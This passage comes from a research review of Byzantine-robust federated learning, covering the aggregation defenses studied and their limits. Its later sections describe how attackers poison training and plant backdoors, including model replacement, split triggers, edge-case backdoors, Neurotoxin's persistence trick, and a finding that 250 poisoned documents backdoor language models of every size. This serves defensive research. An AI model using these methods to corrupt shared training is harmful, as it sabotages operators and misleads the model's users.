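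Shejwalkar and Houmansadr concluded that neither distances nor separate checks on each parameter can filter out such updates. Their own defense, divide-and-conquer (DnC), looks for the direction in which the updates vary most. In the example, honest updates differ by about σ along the direction of the attack, while the attackers' updates are 470σ away, so the attack is easy to detect along that direction even though it is invisible in any single parameter.

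The computation needed to find that direction grows with the cube of the number of parameters. DnC therefore examines a random sample of parameters, removes the updates that lie furthest out along the main direction, and repeats this with new samples. It keeps only the updates that survive every time. On CIFAR10, the strongest attack against the best of the older rules reduced accuracy by up to 36.8 points. With DnC, accuracy fell by at most 6.1 points, even under an attack designed against it.

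DnC can miss a large change to a single parameter because it checks only a sample of the parameters. If the server samples 10,000 out of a million, each sample has a 1% chance of including the changed one. DnC's guarantee also assumes that all honest participants get their data from the same source.

### Defenses that remember earlier rounds

A shift of half a standard deviation would do little harm in a single round. It matters because the attackers repeat it every round, while honest errors change from round to round. A server that checks each round separately can't distinguish ten attackers who always send high values from ten honest participants who happen to do so in that round.

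Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, turned this observation into a proof. It covers any method whose result would be the same if the server shuffled the participants' names in each round, which includes the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. For every such method, there are problems on which the cost stays above its minimum by an amount of the order of

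δσ²/μ_c

however long training lasts. Here δ is the share of Byzantine participants and μ_c measures how steeply the bowl-shaped cost function curves. More rounds don't help, and the error grows without limit as the bowl gets flatter.

Their remedy has two parts. In worker momentum, each participant sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

mᵢ ← (1 − β) · gᵢ + β · mᵢ

With β = 0.9, this averages over roughly the last ten rounds and reduces the variance to about a tenth, so the standard deviation falls to about a third. With β = 0.99, the standard deviation falls to about a tenth. Because honest updates now lie closer together, an attacker who has to stay within half a standard deviation has less room.

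The server then combines the running averages by centered clipping. It starts from the previous round's result v and shortens any deviation from v that is longer than a limit τ:

v_new = v + (1/n) · Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

In the seven-value example, with v at 1.0 and τ at 0.2, the server counts each attacker's 100 as 1.2 and gets 1.06, compared with 1.1 for the median. The attackers would get the same result by sending 1.2. Centered clipping also needs far less computation than Krum.

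Karimireddy and colleagues proved that with momentum and a suitable rule, the average squared gradient over T rounds shrinks in proportion to

√((σ²/T) · (1/n + δ))

It therefore approaches zero as training goes on, so attackers can delay training but not stop it short of its goal. If ten of 100 participants are Byzantine, for example, the last bracket is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so by this formula training takes about 11 times as many rounds to reach the same point.

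The proof for centered clipping covers at most 10% Byzantine participants, and its error bound contains a constant of 4,000, so the bound is of little use for predicting the error in practice. The proof also assumes that the same participants are Byzantine in every round. If they could change between rounds, the server's memory would be useless, and the lower bound would apply to every method. Averaging over time removes random noise but not lasting differences between participants' data.

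The combination did much better in experiments than the constants suggest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 model with 25 participants, using five attackers for the small-shift attack and 11 for inner product manipulation. Momentum improved nearly every rule, and centered clipping did almost as well as training without attackers.

They also found that the older rules can fail without any attacker. When half of the training digits belonged to one class and a quarter to another, models trained with the median, the geometric median or Krum learned only those two classes and stopped at 75% accuracy. The updates for rare digits were always in the minority, so the rules treated them as outliers. The researchers warned that language data, which contains many rare cases, could cause the same problem.

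### Persistent attacks and trusted data

Clipping limits a persistent attack but does not stop it. The attackers can work out the previous result v from the models the server sends out. An update whose distance from v is exactly the clipping limit τ is not shortened, so f attackers who all choose the same direction can move the result by fτ/n every round. τ can't be very small, because clipping would then shorten honest updates too.

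*PoisonedFL* (2024) observes that earlier attacks chose a new target in every round, so their effects could partly cancel out over a run. Its attackers keep their updates consistent from round to round. According to *XFED* (2026), they need only the models that the server broadcasts, and no information about honest participants' data or updates. *XFED* proposes an attack in which the malicious participants do not collude. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) introduced Trapsetter, an attack that lowered accuracy by 8–10% more than the strongest earlier attacks. The paper warns against treating existing defenses as secure. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes modern attacks as producing updates that have plausible statistics and distances but still bias the result.

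Some defenses therefore test how each update affects the model's performance on a small dataset that the server trusts. In 2019, Fang and colleagues had the server combine the updates with and without each participant's, then reject the participants whose updates most increased the model's loss on the trusted data. This cut the error rate under an attack on the trimmed mean from 23% to 12%, the same as without an attack. Under an attack on Krum, the error rate was 58% even with the defense.

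Shejwalkar and Houmansadr then broke the defense with crude, enormous updates. The underlying rule already discards such updates, so leaving one out hardly changes the combined model, and the malicious updates score about as well as the honest ones. As a result, the server throws out some honest updates and lets some enormous ones through.

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, in *Bant* (2026), test each update alone, which closes this gap. The server calculates how far a step with only participant i's update would reduce the loss F on the trusted data:

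θᵢ = F(x) − F(x − γ · gᵢ)

Participants get weight in proportion to this reduction in loss, blended with the weight they earned in earlier rounds, so an honest participant doesn't lose its standing because of one unlucky update. The server ignores any update that increases the loss in the current round, even if its sender has a good record.

The method relies on trusted data instead of an honest majority, so it needs only one reliably honest participant. *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks* (2026), published by MBZUAI, the university where several of the researchers work, reports results on heart recordings, with a maximum score of 1. When 60% of participants trained on randomly flipped labels, Bant scored 0.956, while Zeno, an older defense that also uses trusted data, scored 0.014. When 80% of participants used inner product manipulation, a variant called SimBant scored 0.955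 and most competitors scored below 0.20. SimBant compares the predictions of each participant's model with those of the server's model. *LiBRA* (2026) also selects participants by their models' raw outputs.

These shares of attackers are much higher than any median-style rule can tolerate. But the server needs data resembling the participants' own, which may be hard to get where privacy was the reason for using federated learning. The error bound of Molodtsov and colleagues includes a term for the mismatch between the trusted sample and the real data, and this term shrinks only as the sample grows. Their theorem for Bant also assumes a convex cost function, so it doesn't cover neural networks. And the test can detect only harm that shows up on the trusted examples.

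### How many attackers are realistic?

Most of these experiments assume that attackers control at least 20% of participants. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued that this greatly exaggerates the danger. Google's keyboard app, which learns from its users' phones, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. The researchers, two of whom worked at Google, considered 0.1% realistic for attackers who can only poison data and 0.01% for those who can send any update.

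At those levels, even plain averaging mostly withstood the attacks. A CIFAR10 model's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% under data poisoning and to 82.9% under arbitrary updates. With robust rules, attackers making up 1% of participants lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Shrinking every update above a certain size protected the model as well as the more elaborate rules did. It also didn't lower accuracy when there was no attack, whereas accuracy with 1,000 honest participants fell from 86.6% to 84.2% under the median, 81.1% under Bulyan and 46.9% under Krum.

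This finding is compatible with the claim that a single attacker can ruin an average, although Shejwalkar and colleagues presented the two as contradictory. The claim applies to rounds in which an attacker takes part. If a server picks 50 phones per round and 0.01% of all phones are compromised, an attacker appears in about one round in 200, and the honest participants can repair the model in between.

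The argument is convincing as a case for simple defenses over complicated ones in very large fleets of phones, but not as a case for having no defense. In the same experiments, attackers making up 0.01% of participants cut the accuracy of a handwriting model trained with plain averaging from 83.4% to 73.4%. The study also leaves out backdoors, and its percentages assume that an attacker has to compromise real phones. Fang and colleagues point out that an attacker could add fake devices instead.

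In small groups of organizations such as banks and hospitals, Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective. They considered arbitrary updates unlikely there, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) describes a case in which those safeguards might not be enough. Four suppliers train a model together, and two competitors among them each have a reason to sabotage it. Each reverses its own update and multiplies it by ten, without contacting the other. Half of the standard robust rules in the study failed, as expected when attackers reach the breakdown point.

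Open training runs have neither millions of participants nor contracts between them. Fang and colleagues found that their attacks became effective once attackers made up more than 10–15% of participants, so three or four accounts are enough in a run with 20 participants.

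## How much protection is lost when honest participants hold different data?

Larger batches and momentum reduce the random noise in honest updates, but not the spread caused by heterogeneity, the lasting differences between participants' data. Heterogeneity makes malicious updates harder to tell from honest ones and lowers the share of attackers that any method can withstand.

### Why unusual data looks like an attack

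Suppose 11 honest participants each send a value for one parameter. Six send 1 and five send −1, because their data differ. The average is 0.09, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all give 1. These three rules are designed to find a typical update, and because this group doesn't have one, five of the 11 participants have no influence on the result even though nobody has attacked.

A participant with rare data is more easily mistaken for an attacker. If only one hospital treats a certain disease, its update may lie far from all the others, as an attacker's might. The server receives only the updates, so it can't determine whether an update it discards is an attack or the only one trained on cases of that disease.

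In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) measured this loss on handwritten digits, without any attackers. Each digit had about half as many examples as the one before, so the most common was 500 times as frequent as the rarest. The researchers sorted the examples by digit and gave each participant one consecutive block. These proportions imply that a single participant held every example of the five rarest digits.

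Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while the median reached 80.4%. The second figure overstates the median's performance, because the test set had the same proportions of each digit as the training set. A model that recognizes only the two most common digits would score about 75%, and one that recognizes only the three most common would score about 87%.

Larger batches don't help when participants hold different data, because a participant that holds only zeros will send an update based only on zeros, however many it uses. They do solve a similar problem when all participants draw from the same source, because each batch contains more of the rare digits.

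### The mimic attack

Attackers can create such an imbalance on purpose. In the mimic attack, introduced by Karimireddy and colleagues, all attackers copy the update of one honest participant, giving that participant's data too much weight. If two attackers join the 11 participants above and copy one of those sending −1, there are seven values of −1 and six of 1. The median changes from 1 to −1, while the average only moves from 0.09 to −0.08.

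A filter that looks for implausible updates can't catch the copies, because an honest participant produced the original. The server could search for exact duplicates, but small random changes to each copy would defeat that check.

The table shows the accuracy of digit classifiers, in percent. The mimic tests used 25 participants, five of them attackers, and data in which every digit was equally common. When honest participants held different data, each had examples of essentially one digit.

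| Rule | No attack, similar data | No attack, different data | Mimic, similar data | Mimic, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

Copying an honest participant's update does little when participants hold similar data, since the copied update resembles everyone else's. When their data differ, the attack hurts Krum most, because the five copies and the original form a tight cluster. Centered clipping does well because it shortens distant updates instead of discarding them, so every participant keeps some influence.

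### The lower breakdown point

To state how much protection is lost to heterogeneity, researchers need a way to measure heterogeneity. The simplest measure is a fixed limit G² on the variance of honest participants' gradients, but no such limit holds even in some very simple problems. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and two honest participants have gradients θ and 0. The variance is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² when θ is large enough.

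Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore used a more flexible condition, (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity. It requires that, for every possible model θ,

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇L(θ)‖²

Here Lᵢ is the loss on participant i's data, L is the average loss over the n − f honest participants, and ∇ denotes a gradient. The sum runs over the same honest participants. G measures the disagreement that remains at the best common model, where the average gradient is zero. B measures how fast disagreement grows as the average gradient gets longer. In the example with gradients θ and 0, the average gradient is θ/2, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

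Their theorem covers smooth, bowl-shaped average costs with G above zero. A method can guarantee a finite error only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

and its error ε must then be at least

ε ≥ (G²/(8μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

The error ε is how far the final model's average cost across honest participants exceeds the lowest possible average. The constant μ measures how steeply the cost curves upward around its minimum. As before, f of the n participants are Byzantine. The table shows how the breakdown point and the last factor of the error change with B.

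| B | Breakdown point | f/(n − (2 + B²)f) for n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.143 |
| 2 | 17% | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 12% | 0.571 |
| 2.83 (B² = 8) | 10% | no bound |

With ten attackers among 100 participants, raising B from 0 to 1 increases the minimum error by only 14%. But the error rises steeply near the breakdown point, and once B² reaches 8, no method can guarantee any protection against ten attackers.

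### Two scenarios that look the same

The proof constructs two situations that the server can't tell apart. It divides the participants into three groups, whose costs depend on the distance between the model θ and a preferred model:

1. The first f participants have the cost (α/2) · ‖θ − z‖², so they prefer the model z.
2. The middle n − 2f participants have the cost (1/(2K)) · ‖θ‖². They prefer the model 0, but only weakly if K is large.
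3. The last f participants have the cost (α/2) · ‖θ‖², so they strongly prefer 0.

In one scenario, the last group is Byzantine and the other two are honest. In the other, only the first group is Byzantine. The attackers behave exactly as honest participants with those loss functions would, so the server receives the same updates in both scenarios and must return the same model. The best model for the honest participants is close to z in the first scenario and exactly 0 in the second, so whatever the server returns is far from the best model in at least one scenario.

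With 100 participants and ten attackers, the middle group has 80 members. In the extreme case, their loss is flat, so their gradients are zero. Of the other 20 participants, ten pull toward z and ten pull toward 0. The server's safest choice is halfway between 0 and z, but its error still grows with the square of the distance between them, which the attackers can make as large as they like.

This case also explains why the limit is B² = 8. If 80 honest gradients are zero and ten equal a, the average is a/9 and the variance is 8a²/81, which is eight times the square of the average. The condition permits this only if B² is at least 8. With a smaller B, the middle group's losses can't be so flat, so the group pulls the first scenario's best model back toward 0, and G limits how far away z can be.

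An honest majority therefore isn't enough if most of its members have no data on the matter in dispute. In a group of 100 hospitals, if only ten honest ones have data on a disease, ten attackers can contest what the model learns about it, and the other 80 can't settle the question.

### How close real rules come to the limit

Allouah and colleagues also proved what training can achieve when every participant uses all of its data in each step. With an aggregation rule whose robustness coefficient is κ, the average squared gradient falls to at most

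κG²/(1 − κB²)

provided that κB² is below 1. For the best conceivable rule, κ is f/(n − 2f), and this expression becomes G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f), the same as the theorem's limit apart from constants. Known rules fall short of this. With ten attackers among 100, and again ignoring constants, the trimmed mean has a κ of 0.14, so its guarantee lasts until B² is about 7. The median has a κ of 1.27, so its guarantee ends at a B² of about 0.8.

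One test had ten honest participants, each holding images of a single digit, and one to nine attackers who reversed their updates. Four standard rules, all strengthened with nearest-neighbor mixing, failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the participants. The old limit of one half could not explain these failures. But differences in data don't always do this much damage. In a simple regression task with seven honest participants, each holding one data point, training still succeeded against three attackers.

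Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, extended the analysis to gradients with sampling noise of variance σ². They proved that without momentum, the remaining error is of the order of

κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²)

Momentum removes the σ² part but leaves the G² part. A better analysis of the same algorithms can't remove the G² part, because matching lower bounds have been proved.

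One way to avoid this loss is to make G zero. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that a large enough neural network may fit every honest participant's data at once. The honest gradients then shrink to zero near the end of training, and attackers stand out. Their proof that training reaches this point requires B² to be below 1/(60cδ), where δ is the Byzantine share and c is a constant of the aggregation rule. With 10% attackers and c = 1, B² has to be below 0.17. In their experiments, larger networks had a smaller B². But no model of any size can fit all the data if participants want different answers to the same question.

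### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing to keep robust rules from reflecting only one part of the data. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of s updates, averages each bucket and applies a robust rule to the averages. In the example with six values of 1 and five of −1, setting s = 2 produces many buckets that contain one of each and average 0. The median of the bucket averages is 0 in about seven shuffles out of eight and 0.5 in the rest.

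Putting s participants in each bucket reduces the variance among honest averages by a factor of s, but one attacker can spoil a whole bucket. Ten attackers among 100 participants can spoil up to ten of the 50 buckets, or 20%, when each bucket holds two participants. With five participants per bucket, they can spoil up to ten of the 20 buckets, or half, which is the median's breakdown point.

Groups of two were enough to improve accuracy in the digit experiments. When participants held different data and there were no attackers, the median's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 95.6%, and the geometric median's rose from 82.6% to 97.3%. Under the mimic attack, the median rose from 64.3% to 78.6% and the geometric median from 78.9% to 91.2%. Krum also improved from 37.3%, but reached only 53.2%.

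### Nearest-neighbor mixing

Bucketing's protection depends on a random shuffle, and each round gives attackers another chance at a favorable one. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah et al.) removes this randomness with nearest-neighbor mixing. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule.

With the 11 honest values and f set to 2, each update becomes an average of nine updates. The values of 1 become 0.33 and the values of −1 become −0.11, so the median is 0.33 instead of 1. If two attackers copy a −1, the median is −0.27 with mixing and −1 without it. Mixing can also move the median further from the honest average. In the earlier seven-value example, where two attackers send 1.2 and the honest average is 1.0, it moves the median from 1.1 to 1.14.

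If a rule has the coefficient κ, mixing gives it a new one of at most

κ′ ≤ (8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1)

With one attacker among 100 participants, this bound reduces a coefficient of 1 to 0.16. With ten attackers, it gives 1.78, so the proof doesn't guarantee any improvement. The computation needed to find the neighbors grows with n² · d, as it does for Krum.

The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. Allouah and colleagues trained digit classifiers with 17 participants, four of them attackers, and very uneven data. The table shows each rule's accuracy under the worst of five attacks, compared with 98.0% for plain averaging without attackers.

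| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbor mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Bucketing made the geometric median worse. Pairing 17 participants produces nine buckets, and four attackers can spoil four of them, which is close to half. The accuracies are the best each model reached during training. Stopping at that point requires clean test data, so a server without it might end up with a worse model.

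The mimic attack was the mildest of the five against nearest-neighbor mixing, which kept accuracy at 96% or more. But the damage depends on which honest participant the attackers copy. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) describes a version that copies an honest outlier with other honest updates around it. This version was often the most damaging attack in the paper's tests, including against bucketing and nearest-neighbor mixing.

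Both methods can bring a weak rule closer to the theoretical limit, but neither can raise the breakdown point above 1/(2 + B²) or remove the error that G causes. They also don't fully protect rare data. Suppose that one of 100 participants has an unusual update, and the server allows for ten attackers. The unusual update may not be among the 90 nearest neighbors of any other participant's update. It then appears only in its own mixture, with a weight of 1/90, and the robust rule may discard that mixture.

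### Learned weights and private fine-tuning

After a server removes suspected attackers, the remaining participants may hold too few examples of some categories. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, address this by learning each participant's weight wᵢ together with the model. Their method, FedLAW, looks for the model and weights that minimize

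w₁ · L₁(θ) + w₂ · L₂(θ) + … + wₙ · Lₙ(θ)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. No weight may exceed a cap, and only a limited number may be above zero. With the tightest cap, the server would drop f participants and weight the rest equally. A looser cap lets it give some honest participants more weight than others. The server computes a trial model, collects participants' losses and gradients on it, and then adjusts the weights, so each step requires two rounds of communication.

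Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW with 200 participants, of whom 10–40% were attackers. On CIFAR10 with moderately uneven data and 40% of participants flipping labels, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for Bulyan, the best alternative. With very uneven data and 40% of participants reversing their gradients, its lead was smaller, at 59.4% against 56.2%. Against the small-shift attack from *A Little Is Enough*, FedLAW only matched the strongest older defenses.

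The theoretical error bound still grows with heterogeneity, and the tests' five attacks did not include the mimic attack. The objective may also reduce the influence of honest participants with unusual or difficult examples. For a fixed model, the server can lower the weighted loss by shifting weight to participants whose losses are already low.

Nearest-neighbor mixing can also expose private data held by hospitals or banks, because the server has to compare their individual updates. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) combines mixing with secret sharing. Each participant splits its update into random-looking pieces and distributes them among the others, who do the calculations on the pieces. The server obtains the distances between updates and between mixtures, and the final result, but not the updates themselves.

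A test of privacy-preserving mixing used 40 participants, ten of them Byzantine, with digit data divided unevenly among them. Under a label-flipping attack, mixing raised Krum's accuracy from 62.1% to 89.7%. Under inner product manipulation, accuracy rose from 23.5% to only 52.2%, so a strong attack still keeps much of its effect.

Egger and Bitar also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences. Three of the 15 participants were Byzantine and used the small-shift attack. To keep the cryptography practical, each participant measured how the loss changed when it moved the model slightly in five random directions, and sent those five numbers instead of a gradient of 355 million. Private Krum and Multi-Krum with mixing did about as well as a trimmed mean without privacy. However, mixing improved Multi-Krum less in fine-tuning than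 in training from scratch. The experiment covers only one small classification task, so it provides little evidence about training a large model to generate text.

### Random shards of one dataset

Organizers of training runs that pool computing power can avoid much of the problem by shuffling one public dataset and assigning random shards (portions) to participants. Everyone's data then come from the same source, so for large shards G and B are close to zero and the breakdown point returns to nearly one half. Attackers can then exploit little besides sampling noise.

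Access to the full dataset also gives the organizers other defenses, such as assigning the same examples to several participants and comparing the results. But random shards only help if participants train on them, which is why Gauntlet, the validator system for Covenant-72B, tests updates on assigned data. Rare examples also remain rare under random sharding. If a language makes up one text in 100,000, most batches will contain none of it, and a median can still suppress what the model would learn from the few that do.

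This solution isn't available when data, such as hospital records, must stay with the participants. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that filtering outliers may discard minority perspectives, and describes a basic trade-off between robustness and inclusion.

### Many local steps between updates

If participants' data differ, the many local steps of *DiLoCo*-style training move each copy of the model toward the best solution for its own participant's data, an effect known as client drift. *GradSkip* (2022) notes that client drift disappears when all participants have identical datasets. Random shards therefore also reduce drift, although the copies still move apart somewhat because they train on different samples.

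Local steps also have an advantage, because a pseudo-gradient combines many gradients and their random errors partly cancel out. For H local steps, Allouah and colleagues proved that the error attackers can sustain is of the order of

κ(σ²/H + G²)

in the case where B is zero. With H = 30, as in Covenant-72B, the noise term falls to a thirtieth, while the heterogeneity term stays the same. This is especially useful for phones, which may take part too rarely to build up momentum over several rounds. In image-recognition tests with 150 participants, 10% or 20% of them Byzantine, increasing the number of local steps from 5 to 35 improved accuracy under the stronger attacks.

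The proof requires participants to make each local step smaller, roughly in proportion to 1/H, where H is the number of local steps between exchanges. Thirty local steps then move the model about as far as one ordinary step, and the benefit resembles that of a larger batch. If the steps keep their usual size, the drift term in the proof grows roughly with H². *DiLoCo* and Covenant-72B use local steps to make more progress between exchanges, and they would lose that benefit if they made the steps this small. For such runs, the theorem doesn't establish that more local training makes robust aggregation safer, particularly if participants choose their own data.

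## Can a minority plant a backdoor without being noticed?

Unlike sabotage, a backdoor has almost no effect on a model's overall accuracy. If the trigger appears in one test example in a million, a model that gets all of those examples wrong loses only 0.0001 percentage points of accuracy. The average loss also barely changes, so testing each update on trusted data, as Bant does, may not detect the backdoor.

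Robust aggregation limits how much error attackers can introduce, but not how they use that error. Attackers who use it to sabotage training have to overcome the honest updates, which counteract the damage in the next round. A backdoor may meet less resistance, because a large model's parameters can change in many ways that hardly affect ordinary inputs, and training on honest data may do little to reverse such changes.

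### Replacing the model in one round

A participant who simply trains on examples with the trigger achieves little, because averaging dilutes its update. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, introduced a stronger method called model replacement. The attacker trains a backdoored model X, starting from the current model xₜ, and sends

γ · (X − xₜ)

where γ cancels the weight that the server gives to one update. If that weight is 1/100, γ is 100. Late in training, the honest updates nearly cancel one another out, so the new shared model is approximately X. The attacker doesn't need to know the honest updates.

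In one experiment, 100 participants trained a CIFAR10 classifier, and the attacker wanted it to label cars with a certain feature, such as green paint, as birds. In another, about 80,000 participants trained a model to predict the next word, and the attacker wanted it to suggest a chosen word after a certain phrase. One attacker taking part in one round raised the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task, though the backdoor then gradually faded. Data poisoning alone failed in the same test.

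Attackers who could take part repeatedly needed eight of the 80,000 participants to reach an average backdoor accuracy of 50% in word prediction. To reach the same accuracy by data poisoning, they would need 400 participants according to the paper's introduction, or 2.5% (about 2,000) according to its results section. By either figure, data poisoning needs at least 50 times as many.

An update multiplied by 100 should be easy to spot if the server can see it. But many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects participants' privacy by showing the server only the sum of the updates. This also prevents the server from checking individual updates or applying Krum or the median. Where the server can see individual updates, the attacker can add a penalty to its own training for anything the server's checks would flag as abnormal. Under Krum, the attacker doesn't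 need to enlarge its update, because the server applies only the update that Krum selects.

*A Little Is Enough* also describes a backdoor attack. The attackers train on the backdoor but keep each parameter close to the honest average, within the same small range as in their sabotage attack. With fewer than a quarter of the participants, they planted backdoors in MNIST and CIFAR10 models without reducing accuracy.

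### Splitting the trigger among attackers

In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) of 2020, several attackers each train on one piece of a trigger, such as one of several small colored rectangles. The finished model responds when all the pieces appear together. The attackers also enlarge their updates, according to *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023). *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) describes DBA as more successful and stealthier than a single-trigger attack, even though the complete trigger never appears in training.

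Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, showed that this reputation comes from an unfair comparison. DBA's supporters had compared several attackers, each using one piece of the trigger, with a single attacker using the complete trigger. Lian and colleagues added the case in which the same number of attackers all use the complete trigger, and carried out 875 training runs on image classifiers.

The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen answer. Adding attackers raised it by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the split and unsplit versions were tuned equally. In one setting, a single attacker who took part four times achieved a success rate within 6.1 points of that of four attackers. The number of malicious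 updates the server accepts therefore matters much more than the split, and a Sybil attacker can increase that number by registering more accounts.

Splitting did help when the pieces were far apart, in the corners of the picture. But models trained on pieces usually didn't need the complete trigger. The best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the complete trigger's success, compared with 19% for models trained on the complete trigger. A defense that removes the response to the complete trigger could therefore leave a model still responding to individual pieces, so its developers need to test the pieces too.

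### Rare inputs

An attacker can also target inputs that occur naturally but rarely. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, called this an edge-case backdoor. In their CIFAR10 test, the attacker labeled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR10 contains no pictures of these planes, so honest participants had no correctly labeled examples to counteract the false labels.

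The attacks worked when 0.5–1% of participants were malicious. Attackers who controlled their own training and kept their updates below a size limit got past all five defenses tested: clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and a small amount of random noise. Attackers who could only poison data got past clipping and the geometric median, but Krum and Multi-Krum stopped them on image tasks.

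But that protection also excluded honest participants whose data could have corrected the backdoor. In another test, ten honest participants had correctly labeled Southwest pictures, and Krum never selected an update from any of them. When honest participants held half of the rare pictures and the server used their updates, the attack became weaker but still worked fairly well.

### Is detection computationally hard?

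Wang and colleagues also argued that backdoors are difficult to rule out in principle. Their first theorem starts from adversarial examples, inputs with a small, carefully chosen change that makes a normal model give a wrong answer. If a change of size ε is enough for each of m inputs, an attacker can get the same wrong answers for the unchanged inputs by altering one layer's parameters W to W′, where

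‖W′ − W‖ ≤ ε · √m / ρ

ρ measures how distinct the layer's responses to different examples are. All other answers on the dataset stay the same. Nobody knows how to eliminate adversarial examples, so nobody can guarantee that a model has no backdoors.

However, the theorem assumes that the layer's responses to all the examples are linearly independent, which requires at least as many units in the layer as there are examples. For CIFAR10's 50,000 training pictures, that would mean an extremely wide layer of at least 50,000 units.

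Wang and colleagues' second argument concerns detecting a backdoor in a finished model. Suppose the defender has the model and a function that gives the right answer for every input, and wants to know whether the two ever differ. They proved that this problem is NP-hard by translating the logic problem 3-SAT into it. A fast method that worked for every network would therefore provide a fast way to solve every problem in the large class NP, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

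Detecting backdoors is NP-hard in general, so no fast test can work on every model unless P = NP. This doesn't show that backdoors in actual trained models are hard to find, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case. The formal problem also counts every wrong answer as a backdoor, including ordinary mistakes.

A third result covers searches that follow gradients toward a possible trigger. Wang and colleagues construct two networks that differ only in a tiny region of possible inputs. Outside that region the output is flat, so no gradient points toward it. Their proof sketch defines the region as the inputs whose values average more than 1/2, but half of all random inputs meet that condition. Raising the threshold to 3/4 repairs the argument, because a random picture of CIFAR10's size, with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, then has less than one chance in 10¹⁶⁶ of falling in the region. The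 models that responded to single pieces of a trigger suggest that real backdoors may be less isolated.

### Keeping a backdoor in place

Most backdoors fade once the attacker leaves, because honest updates change the same parameters. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors with common trigger phrases faded faster, probably because similar phrases occurred in honest participants' data.

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) uses the fact that most of a gradient's length comes from a small number of parameters. The attacker finds the parameters that changed most in the previous round's combined update and avoids changing them, so the backdoor depends on parameters that honest participants rarely change much.

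Zhang and colleagues tested Neurotoxin on a word predictor trained on Reddit posts, with 8,000 devices, ten of which took part in each round. The server clipped large updates. After the attacker stopped, an ordinary backdoor's accuracy fell below 50% within 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. With Neurotoxin, it stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. Across ten language and image tasks, they found that Neurotoxin typically made backdoors last about twice as long.

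It is often unclear how long backdoors last in other attacks. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of coordinated backdoors, and 12 of them didn't report what happened during honest training after the attack.

### Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether attackers need a huge number of poisoned documents when models learn from so much text. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Models of every size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. Some models of the two smallest sizes used half or double that ratio.

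Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The goal was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 such documents randomly through the training data.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues judged success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as a success, and the poisoned models exceeded 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

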